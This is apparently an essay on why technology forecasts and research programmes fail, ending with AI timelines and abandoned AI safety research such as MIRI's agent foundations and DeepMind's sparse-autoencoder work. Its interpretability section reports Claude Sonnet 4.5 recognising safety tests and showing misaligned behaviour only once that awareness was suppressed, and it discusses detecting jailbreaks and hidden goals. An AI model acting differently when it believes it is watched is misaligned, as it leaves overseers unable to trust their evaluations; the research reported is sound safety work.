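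MITI's Fifth Generation project mostly followed its schedule. Its budget roughly tripled between the first stage and the last, but a plan that moves from basic research to building large machines would cost more each stage anyway. By the end of 1992, MITI had spent almost the whole budget and the foreign evaluators were urging it to carry on. If past spending had been driving the decision, stopping should have been hardest then, but MITI paid for a small follow-on and then stopped.

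The researchers weren't especially attached to their earlier work either, since they gave up Prolog in the mid-1980s.

Sticking with logic programming after other approaches had begun to look better does look like escalation, but an official who had promised the Ministry of Finance a thousand-processor machine would have been just as bound by that promise if the project had spent nothing. He was constrained by his reputation and the budgeting rules. Showing a sunk-cost effect would require evidence that officials at the end of 1988 kept logic programming because they had already spent about ¥30 billion, and would have dropped it if they had made the same promise but spent only ¥3 billion.

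The expert-system boom could have grown without a sunk-cost effect, which requires someone who has already paid and is deciding whether to pay again. Much of the money came from companies and investors who were paying for the first time, because they believed a forecast and could see others acting on it. Many early customers stopped buying after a trial, despite having already paid. The market shrank within a few years of its peak, although the firms' investors had just spent a great deal.

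Digital's program for configuring computers was expensive to maintain, but it probably saved far more than its upkeep cost, so Digital had good reason to continue it regardless of what it had already spent.

Public spending on AI in the same years offers a small parallel to the aeroplane. DARPA cut its AI budget in 1987 under Schwartz, who had just taken over the office and hadn't made the original promises. As with Eisenhower and Kennedy, he may not have been attached to past spending, or he may have thought less of the field.

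Some individual companies probably kept a disappointing expert system because it had been expensive to build. Finding out how many would require records from a large number of companies, showing what each had spent, how well its system worked and when the company abandoned it. If the companies that had spent more kept equally poor systems for longer, that would be a sunk-cost effect, provided that something other than enthusiasm had led them to spend more.

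## How typical are such failures among technology forecasts?

The nuclear aeroplane, the Fifth Generation project and the expert-system boom were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often technology programmes fail. Someone looking for three well-documented failures would find them whether 10 or 90 of every 100 confident programmes disappointed their sponsors.

The records also overrepresent failures. GAO's auditors could list the aeroplane programme's empty laboratory and unused hangar, but nobody audits a government's decision not to fund something that would have worked. Once a programme succeeds, people think of the result as equipment and forget that it was a forecast.

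### Missiles, breeder reactors and neural networks

The Army Air Forces hired the aircraft maker Convair to study an intercontinental missile in April 1946, a month before hiring Fairchild to study the nuclear aeroplane. The missile looked no more promising than the aeroplane. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, had told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody would build an accurate one for a very long time. The Air Force cancelled Convair's project in 1947, and Convair flew its test rockets with the leftover money, much as the aeroplane's contractors carried on in 1953.

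In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised that the United States could have an intercontinental missile by about 1960 if it treated the work as urgent. The Atlas missile went into service in the autumn of 1959, roughly on schedule. Its first two test flights had failed in 1957, eleven years after the first contract, and a sceptic could reasonably have argued then for stopping the work.

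Both programmes struggled with weight. Early atomic warheads were so heavy that a missile would have needed an enormous rocket. Physicists then learned to make light hydrogen bombs, which were also powerful enough that the missile didn't have to land so precisely. This reduced the missile's main obstacle, while the aeroplane's shield stayed about as heavy as ever. That difference was probably a better guide to the outcome than how confident the sponsors were or how long they had worked on each project.

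Fast breeder reactors were a larger failure than the aeroplane, though the forecast behind them was more respectable. Ordinary reactors use less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. A breeder turns much of the rest into plutonium and can make more fuel than it burns. Planners in most industrial countries expected nuclear power to grow so fast that uranium would run short and breeders would have to take over. Nuclear power grew much more slowly and uranium stayed plentiful. Breeders were also expensive and hard to keep running, and most designs used liquid sodium, which burns in air, as the coolant.

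West Germany spent about DM 7 billion on a breeder reactor at Kalkar, finished it in 1985 and never ran it. France spent about 60 billion francs on its Superphénix breeder and closed it in the late 1990s. Japan spent more than ¥1 trillion on Monju, which ran for about 250 days before the government abandoned it in 2016. Together, all countries spent tens of billions of dollars on breeders, several times the cost of the nuclear aeroplane. Russia runs two large fast reactors, so the engineering was possible, and the planners' error, as with the aeroplane, was mostly about whether the technology was needed.

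Funders made the opposite mistake with neural networks, whose researchers relied on small grants in 1985 while companies poured money into expert systems. Interest rose after 1986, when an improved training method became widely known, and then faded again. In 2004 a Canadian research institute began giving a group led by Geoffrey Hinton a few hundred thousand dollars a year. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games, and today's AI descends from that line of work. More money in 1985 might not have sped up this progress much, since computers were too slow. But the grants that sustained the field were tiny compared with the Fifth Generation's ¥54 billion, so funders could easily have paid for both.

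These comparisons are also hand-picked. They show that each kind of outcome happens, but estimating a failure rate requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale, and published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). About 45 per cent of the forecasts received an average grade of at least "a good prediction" that had come true.

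Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, compared that figure with the confidence of Kahn and Wiener, who wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. If they meant, as Muehlhauser reads them, that this share would come true, they were far too confident. The passage is a little ambiguous, but his reading is probably right, because Kahn and Wiener listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately.

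About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications came true, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright's explanation was that the costs of computing and communication were already falling steadily in 1967 and kept falling. The experts gave high grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and of computers throughout business, and their worst grades to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. According to the essay *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), anyone who in 1966 had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred, and would have underestimated only electronics.

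That can't be the whole explanation, because Japan's planners and the buyers of expert systems were also betting on computers. The forecast of cheap communication left the method open, with satellites, lasers and light pipes all listed as possibilities. Computers eventually did most of what MITI forecast in 1981, but the ministry had also committed itself to logic programming. A steady cost trend is much more useful for predicting what will be possible than for predicting which approach will achieve it.

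*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), written by two officials of the US Army's research laboratory, reports the most favourable score. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements they felt qualified to judge on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Statements about information technology again scored higher, averaging 0.87 against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

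Their test was generous because it counted a forecast as true if somebody, anywhere in the world, had built and tested the system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. By that standard, a forecast of supersonic airliners would have been entirely right, and Concorde would have counted as a success. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often don't buy a weapon until a war comes, but it leaves out whether the technology was needed, which is where the nuclear aeroplane and the breeders failed. They also left out statements too vague to judge, and they work for an organisation that depends on long-term research budgets.

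The same paper reports much lower success rates from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct only if its error was at most 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast for 20 years ahead could therefore miss by 6 years. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, and 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. Albright, like Kott and Perconti, counted anything that arrived by the final date, however early. Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from that difference in rules, and the lower number is more relevant to a funder who needs to know when a technology will arrive.

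Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. People were also worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself, which fits the case of the aeroplane, whose sponsors had trouble judging the need for it.

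### The science-fiction writers

All these people were professional forecasters, and people may remember them because they forecast well. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid that bias by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction. He had a small firm, Arb Research, search about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and score them. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and its last column counts doubtful cases as misses.

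| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the doubtful cases | Hit rate counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky's published success rates exclude the doubtful cases. This makes the writers look more accurate, because near misses should count as misses, though some of the doubtful cases are too vague to judge. Vagueness can also make a prediction easier to count as correct. Most predictions had no date, so Arb Research usually used the author's average time frame. Some of the successes were also easy, such as Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel. Of his 17 difficult predictions that Arb Research could settle, 1 was right.

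Karnofsky's conclusion that the record is "fine" depends on how hard the predictions were, which he admits is a judgement call. He was also defending his own view that people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. There is better support for his weaker claim that thoughtful people making off-the-cuff guesses about the distant future are sometimes right about things that weren't obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens.

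Karnofsky also cites scores for predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil mostly expected things too soon.

The organisation now called Coefficient Giving investigated how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. Its report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), found that past forecasts provide very little evidence on this question. Many are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how reliable. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so a hit rate of 50 per cent could reflect severe overconfidence or perfect calibration. Almost nobody recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. In a 1981 exercise on mental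 health care, for example, forecasters got 13 out of 18 right. Random guessing would have got about 9 right, but assuming that little would change might have got more, and nobody can now check.

He hired the researchers behind the study with the 14 per cent figure to do a follow-up, but found that hard to learn from as well. He added that many of his own organisation's forecasts about its grants were too imprecise to judge. So the scores don't give funders a reliable failure rate, though they make it hard to defend 90 per cent confidence in a specific long-range forecast.

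### Too soon, then too late

For decades, most AI forecasts were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, experts and amateurs gave much the same answers, and the predictions that had already failed resembled those still open. Forecasters of the nuclear aeroplane had similarly kept their goal four to seven years away. This pattern is a reason to ignore the number 20, not, as people have often claimed, to ignore AI forecasts altogether. A date that always stays 20 years away will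 be too late when the technology arrives.

Since about 2020, the errors have gone in the other direction. According to Forethought, users of the forecasting website Metaculus went from expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) in about 50 years to expecting it in about 5, over a five-year period. Five years of that drop came from time passing, so the expected date moved about 40 years earlier.

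That is a change of opinion, and nobody can score it yet. Forecasts of AI's results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are easier to check. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes forecasts that Steinhardt and his colleagues commissioned in 2021. Progress on a set of mathematical problems was much faster than the forecasters predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports smaller errors for forecasts one year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasts for tests of computer use and hacking were about 13 and 20 percentage points too low, respectively.

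The misses grew in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and other people's.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd, 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
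| Length of task that AI completes four times in five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters (people with the best records on world events): $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| An unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

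Todd was more optimistic about AI's progress than most forecasters, so the typical misses were larger than his. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were the main group to predict progress too early. Things they expected in six months took six to eighteen, which is a good record for people with a commercial interest in AI. Insiders beat outsiders here, unlike in Wise's sample.

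Todd's table overstates the lean towards lateness, though. If something forecast for 2054 happens by 2026, we know the forecast was too late, but we can't know that a 2054 forecast was too early until 2054. The long forecasts that can be scored now are therefore bound to look too late. This doesn't apply to forecasts for a fixed date, such as the end of 2026, which could have missed in either direction. But most of those concern tasks with answers that a computer can check, which AI learns fastest because it can practise on them. Todd thinks most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on jobs and economic output by now.

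### Forecasts that moved later, and back

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published his timelines more openly than almost anyone. The table lists the dates by which he gave even odds, except the last, which is a joint forecast.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 2023 | AI could do 99 per cent of remote jobs | 2027 |
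| December 2025 | An AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all mental work | 2030 |
| April 2026 | Programmers, as above | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | An AI company would sooner lose its human researchers than its AI ones | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Researchers, as above | Likely during 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only rows that share one are strictly comparable. Still, forecasts did move later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's group, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before full automation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date for full automation of coding more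 than a year earlier, a change made within three months.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speed-up in Anthropic's progress due to AI at 1.7 times. It based this on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given that pace a chance of under 4 per cent. The speed-up surprised them after they had lowered their estimate of it in 2025.

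They now think AI will likely be able to replace a company's human researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. But they published this update in a hurry, and it relies heavily on the METR report, which gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the total speed-up.

Other estimates are far apart. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the *State of AI Report*, an investor's annual survey that predicts AGI in 2027, with an expert panel called LEAP, whose median forecast in June was 2050. Part of the 23-year gap is a matter of definition, because the panel defines AGI as AI that beats top experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the cost of a person, while the investor's report doesn't define it. Todd made his formal forecasts for the same panel, whose members mostly expected less progress than he did and so missed by more. That is a reason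 to think 2050 is too late, but not a reason to move all the way to 2027. Toby Ord's median of 2038 lies in between.

### The error a funder should expect

A funder should expect any single forecast of the date to be wrong about the waiting time by a factor of two in either direction, and sometimes by much more. This is a rough judgement, since the scored forecasts are few and differ from one another. Atlas arrived about on time. A computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon and Newell predicted, and AI systems took about a year to reach a FrontierMath score that Todd had expected to take nearly five. For a funder in December 2026 whose central date is the end of 2031, a factor of two gives a range from mid-2029 to the end of 2036.

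Recent experience gives funders reason to expect that AI will be able to do tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code or proving theorems, sooner than most forecasters outside the AI companies predict. The evidence for early dates is much weaker for when AI will change the economy or a government's habits. The history of AI before 2012 and Wise's finding about the effects of technology both point towards delay.

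Funders also have to guess what kind of system will arrive, and hit rates are least informative about that. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that nobody on their list had foreseen. Someone scoring a list of forecasts from 1985 could rate the hopes for expert systems poorly, but would have nowhere to record neural networks.

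## Which AI safety research bets have already been overtaken?

AI safety researchers also have to guess what kind of system will arrive, and some of them have already given up programmes that rested on a wrong guess. Two cases are unusually well documented because the researchers published their reasons for changing course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, worked on a mathematical theory of ideal agents in the years before large language models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into readable features, but turned away from them in March 2025.

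### MIRI's theory of ideal agents

MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI shifted to studying how to make such AI safe.

Soares and Fallenstein set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's best-known research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. Nobody had a working design to study, so they chose problems they expected almost any advanced system to face. They thought solving these would help whether the AI came in ten years or a hundred.

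Soares and Fallenstein explained their plan with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible line of play to its end and reasons backwards. No computer could complete that calculation, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description of general intelligence, and they divided the work on reliable agents into four problems.

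- **World-models:** The standard ideal learner considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees, and gives more weight to simpler ones. It stands outside the world it predicts, but a real AI is part of the world and much smaller than it.
- **Decision theory:** What is the best choice for an ideal agent, for example when other agents can predict what it will do?
- **Logical uncertainty:** Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi should give it a one-in-ten chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because arithmetic already settles the answer.
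- **Vingean reflection:** How can a system rely on a more intelligent one, such as its own improved successor, when it can't predict what the other will do?

The agenda led to some respected mathematics, chiefly logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) also lists new decision theories and early work on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system's mistakes. MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", meaning that people should be able to think about the subject without talking nonsense. It never expected anyone to learn directly from these results how to build a safe AI.

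In 2016, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, organised reviews of five of the best recent results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations". According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the funder's advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. They had identified the risk that MIRI was preparing for the wrong kind of AI, and today's leading systems all use deep learning.

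MIRI already had a hedge, a second agenda designed for machine-learning systems. It announced in *New paper* (2016) that it would spend about half its time on this agenda. According to the wiki page *Agent foundations*, MIRI cancelled the agenda when two of its researchers left.

From 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a third programme, which used much more engineering. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their internal numbers a little at a time to reduce their errors. MIRI wanted a different foundation that people could understand from the start. By 2018 many of its researchers were alarmed at how fast machine learning was improving, but they believed that such systems would be too opaque to align. They were betting that they could find a safer alternative in time, not that deep learning would fail. MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders couldn't judge it,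 and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the programme partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought was left. Some staff went elsewhere, and others tried to rescue the work. Soares still saw some hope in the theory, but MIRI applied the forward-looking rule, noting that time spent on a rescue was time not spent looking for better plans.

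The older theoretical work continued on a smaller scale, but in 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about governments. One staff member dissented in MIRI's announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term.

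MIRI's timelines had also shortened. In 2014 its researchers wrote of "decades", but in a poll in autumn 2023 their median forecast for AGI was nine years. Its errors about timelines and about the paradigm compounded each other, because a theory that needs decades to mature is of little use if AGI is nine years away.

The 2014 agenda's problems were meant to apply to any kind of AI, so it is a little unfair to call it a bet on the wrong kind. But that generality gave it little protection, because somebody still had to connect the theory to the systems that arrived, and companies train language models on text, without writing their goals as a formula. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made the best case for the agenda in 2017. In a passage that appears in a comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, she argued that it was useful to the field as a whole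 because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. That is a good reason for a field to support one such group, even if the group will probably fail.

MIRI's worry about opaque systems has held up better than its remedy.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each stage of processing, a language model represents a word as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single idea. Researchers think networks store more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many numbers, and letting the directions overlap.

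A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activations, turns them into a much longer list of features (131,000 in some of Google DeepMind's versions), nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that are not. Training makes this total as small as possible:

```
(rebuilding error) + λ × (number of active features)
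```

The constant λ is the penalty for each feature the autoencoder uses. In an invented example with two activations and three features, "dog" has the direction (1, 0), "question" has (0, 1) and "French" has (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could represent them as 0.6 of "dog" plus 0.8 of "question", or as 1 of "French". Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but if λ is 0.1, the first has a penalty of 0.2 and the second 0.1, so training favours "French". That answer is wrong if the text was an English question about a dog. The preference for few features is a guess about how networks store ideas, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check it against.

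If the guess were right, the method would let researchers read any activation as a short list of named concepts, and might let them see whether a model was deceiving them. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* extracted readable features from a very small model, and many groups took up the method. They mostly measured progress by how well an autoencoder rebuilt the activations for a given number of active features.

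### What Google DeepMind tested in March 2025

The Google DeepMind team reasoned that if autoencoders would one day be good enough for ambitious tasks, they should already be useful for something. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on spotting user requests with harmful intent, including requests containing a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying.

The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt because, unlike an autoencoder, it learns from labels. But they expected a classifier that used only a few readable features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

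The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the test prompts.

Classifiers that used a single feature did much worse and couldn't even fit the training prompts. Those with about 20 features fitted the training prompts and did well on similar new ones, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations lowered performance by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was discarding useful information.

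The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the training data. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at telling the two sets of training prompts apart, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which made the linear probe's test fairer and probably improved its score.

Smith and colleagues also drew on work by other groups, which had found similar failures when using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested autoencoders where labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, and where the test data differed from the training data, and found no consistent advantage over strong baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that repeatedly misled the researchers, then disappeared once they looked hard for a good simple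 method. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to win, which makes their report more credible. Google DeepMind's team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders and gave its own basic research on them a lower priority, though it kept using them as a tool.

### The turn to "pragmatic interpretability"

Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It asked researchers to judge their work by progress on a concrete safety task and recommended trying the simplest method first. The team admitted "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work, when it had pursued better reconstruction scores without knowing how useful a better score was.

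When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour was zero because the model had learned to recognise tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

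Some critics thought the episode was predictable. One, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community's reverence for a few admired researchers. The disappointment may have been foreseeable, but the stronger complaint is that hardly anyone checked early. Google DeepMind's test needed fewer than 9,000 prompts and used autoencoders the team had already built, so the team could have run something similar several months sooner.

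Defenders of autoencoders have two replies. The first is that detecting harmful intent was the wrong test, because a probe can find only what its makers have labelled, whereas an autoencoder may turn up something nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind largely agrees, and credits autoencoders with helping researchers uncover a model's hidden goal and discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. The second is that Anthropic researchers had found autoencoders slightly better than probes at detecting misuse related to biology, although Smith and colleagues suspected that a better kind of probe would match them.

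The other reply is that the method was still young. Smith and colleagues concede that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better training could fix, and they point to a newer design that had made real progress on some known faults. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is less encouraging. It used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though those designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real networks may differ from artificial data, but this shows that a design can rebuild the data well while missing almost all of the right features.

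*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to the pragmatic standard itself. It argues that methods that look inside a model take extra resources, yet researchers compare them with methods that don't. Research then survives if it improves a score, and nobody asks separately whether it explained anything. The paper's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026. This is a real danger for slow, basic research. However, the autoencoder work of 2024 had no such short-term test, and the team says it learned little in the first six months about whether the idea was sound. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic offers a reasonable compromise, since it explores freely and uses a concrete task mainly as a final check.

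### How quickly did they stop?

The table compares the exits with those of the three historical programmes. The date of the first bad evidence is a matter of judgement in every row.

| Programme | Early bad evidence | Exit | Who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aeroplane | 1953: advisers and the National Security Council turn against it | 1961 | A new president |
| Fifth Generation | Mid-1980s: other approaches look more promising | 1993 | The ministry, a year after the planned end |
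| Expert systems | 1984: AI researchers warn of inflated hopes | Late 1980s | Thousands of separate buyers and investors |
| MIRI's research | 2016: outside reviewers doubt that it suits deep learning | 2020 for the engineering programme, 2023 for research as top priority | Its own leaders |
| Autoencoders at Google DeepMind | 2024: first negative results on practical tasks | March 2025 | The team itself |

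Google DeepMind's team was by far the fastest. MIRI took four to seven years, no quicker than the expert-system market, but its mistake cost far less. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, and four years at that rate would come to about $30 million, compared with $1,040 million for the aeroplane.

In both AI safety cases, the people who had chosen the research also ended it. Soares and Yudkowsky had contributed some of the founding ideas of the 2017 programme. The shift to aeroplanes, by contrast, mostly had to wait for newcomers. This is probably partly because the AI safety researchers had less to lose by stopping, since they had no hangars or production contracts and their skills were useful elsewhere. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers kept their jobs and methods and changed the problems they worked on.

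The funder's behaviour looks more like escalation. After the $500,000 given in 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures, which provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists another $2.65 million over two years, and MIRI reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 alone. These grants supported the institute as a whole, so they don't show that the funder had come to believe in the agenda. In 2016 it also had other reasons to give, including MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem. Still, the funding grew while the main research was private and, as it turned out, failing.

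Both cases also come from a biased sample, because their leaders announced the failure. Most researchers who give up on an idea do so quietly, and others are surely still working on ideas that have been overtaken.

### Was the practical turn a mistake?

Most alignment researchers avoided MIRI's error. From about 2016 they increasingly assumed that advanced AI would be a scaled-up version of existing neural networks, and they studied those networks. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, made the most influential case for this approach. The forecast was right, but in August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that the approach had gone badly wrong in another way.

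Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, claims that alignment researchers helped the leading companies build more powerful AI, and that the term "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning as a result. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers developed this as a step towards supervising AI more capable than people, but it also made language models pleasant to use. Some of these researchers worked on WebGPT, a browsing model meant to be more honest because it could look things up. ChatGPT grew directly out of WebGPT, and its success drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo gives similar accounts of DeepMind and Anthropic.

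Christiano has defended the work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also argued that holding back leaves an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that companies will later make all at once. For example, he would rather a transformative system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company spending only $1 billion could scale up quickly.

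Ngo answers the first point with OpenAI's result that its raters preferred a small model with this training to one more than 100 times larger without it. The comparison probably overstates the method's effect, because the small model was trained to suit those raters' tastes, but it is hard to believe the method made no difference. On overhangs, he replies that safety researchers found reasons to speed up every input to AI progress and always assumed that some other input would limit the pace. This is a good criticism of their reasoning, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He argues more firmly that people whose work tends to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power.

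A related post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, extends the charge to current strategies, including the building of automated alignment researchers.

One reply came from a member of ACS, a small research group that had seen in early 2023 how to make language models much more capable and decided to publish nothing. He wrote that nobody gets credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He also pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity in leaving OpenAI, has an audience because he joined the company. He accepts much of Ngo's diagnosis, but his reply casts doubt on the remedy, since few people will keep turning down money and status for years.

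Defenders of practical work answered an earlier version of this complaint by arguing that reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, or controlling a model that may be misaligned, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can prove in advance that it will. The Sonnet 4.5 case supports them, because researchers had to work on a real, current model to discover that the safety tests had stopped measuring safety.

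Funders who compare agendas in the usual way overlook the risk that safety research will also speed up AI development. MIRI's theory fitted today's systems too poorly to help make them safe, but for the same reason it probably did little to advance them. Research that closely fits the leading systems is more useful for safety, but it is also more likely to be used in the next product.

Ngo favors research that seeks deep scientific understanding. He admires Anthropic's early interpretability work, especially from before it adopted autoencoders, and is now enthusiastic about using the theory of agents to align neural networks. If that works, much more of MIRI's first bet will be reusable than seemed likely in 2020. He also wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and to admit when one proves false. Google DeepMind's team came close to this when it reported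 that its prediction about unfamiliar prompts had failed and moved its effort elsewhere.

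## How should AI safety funders hedge against being wrong about when?

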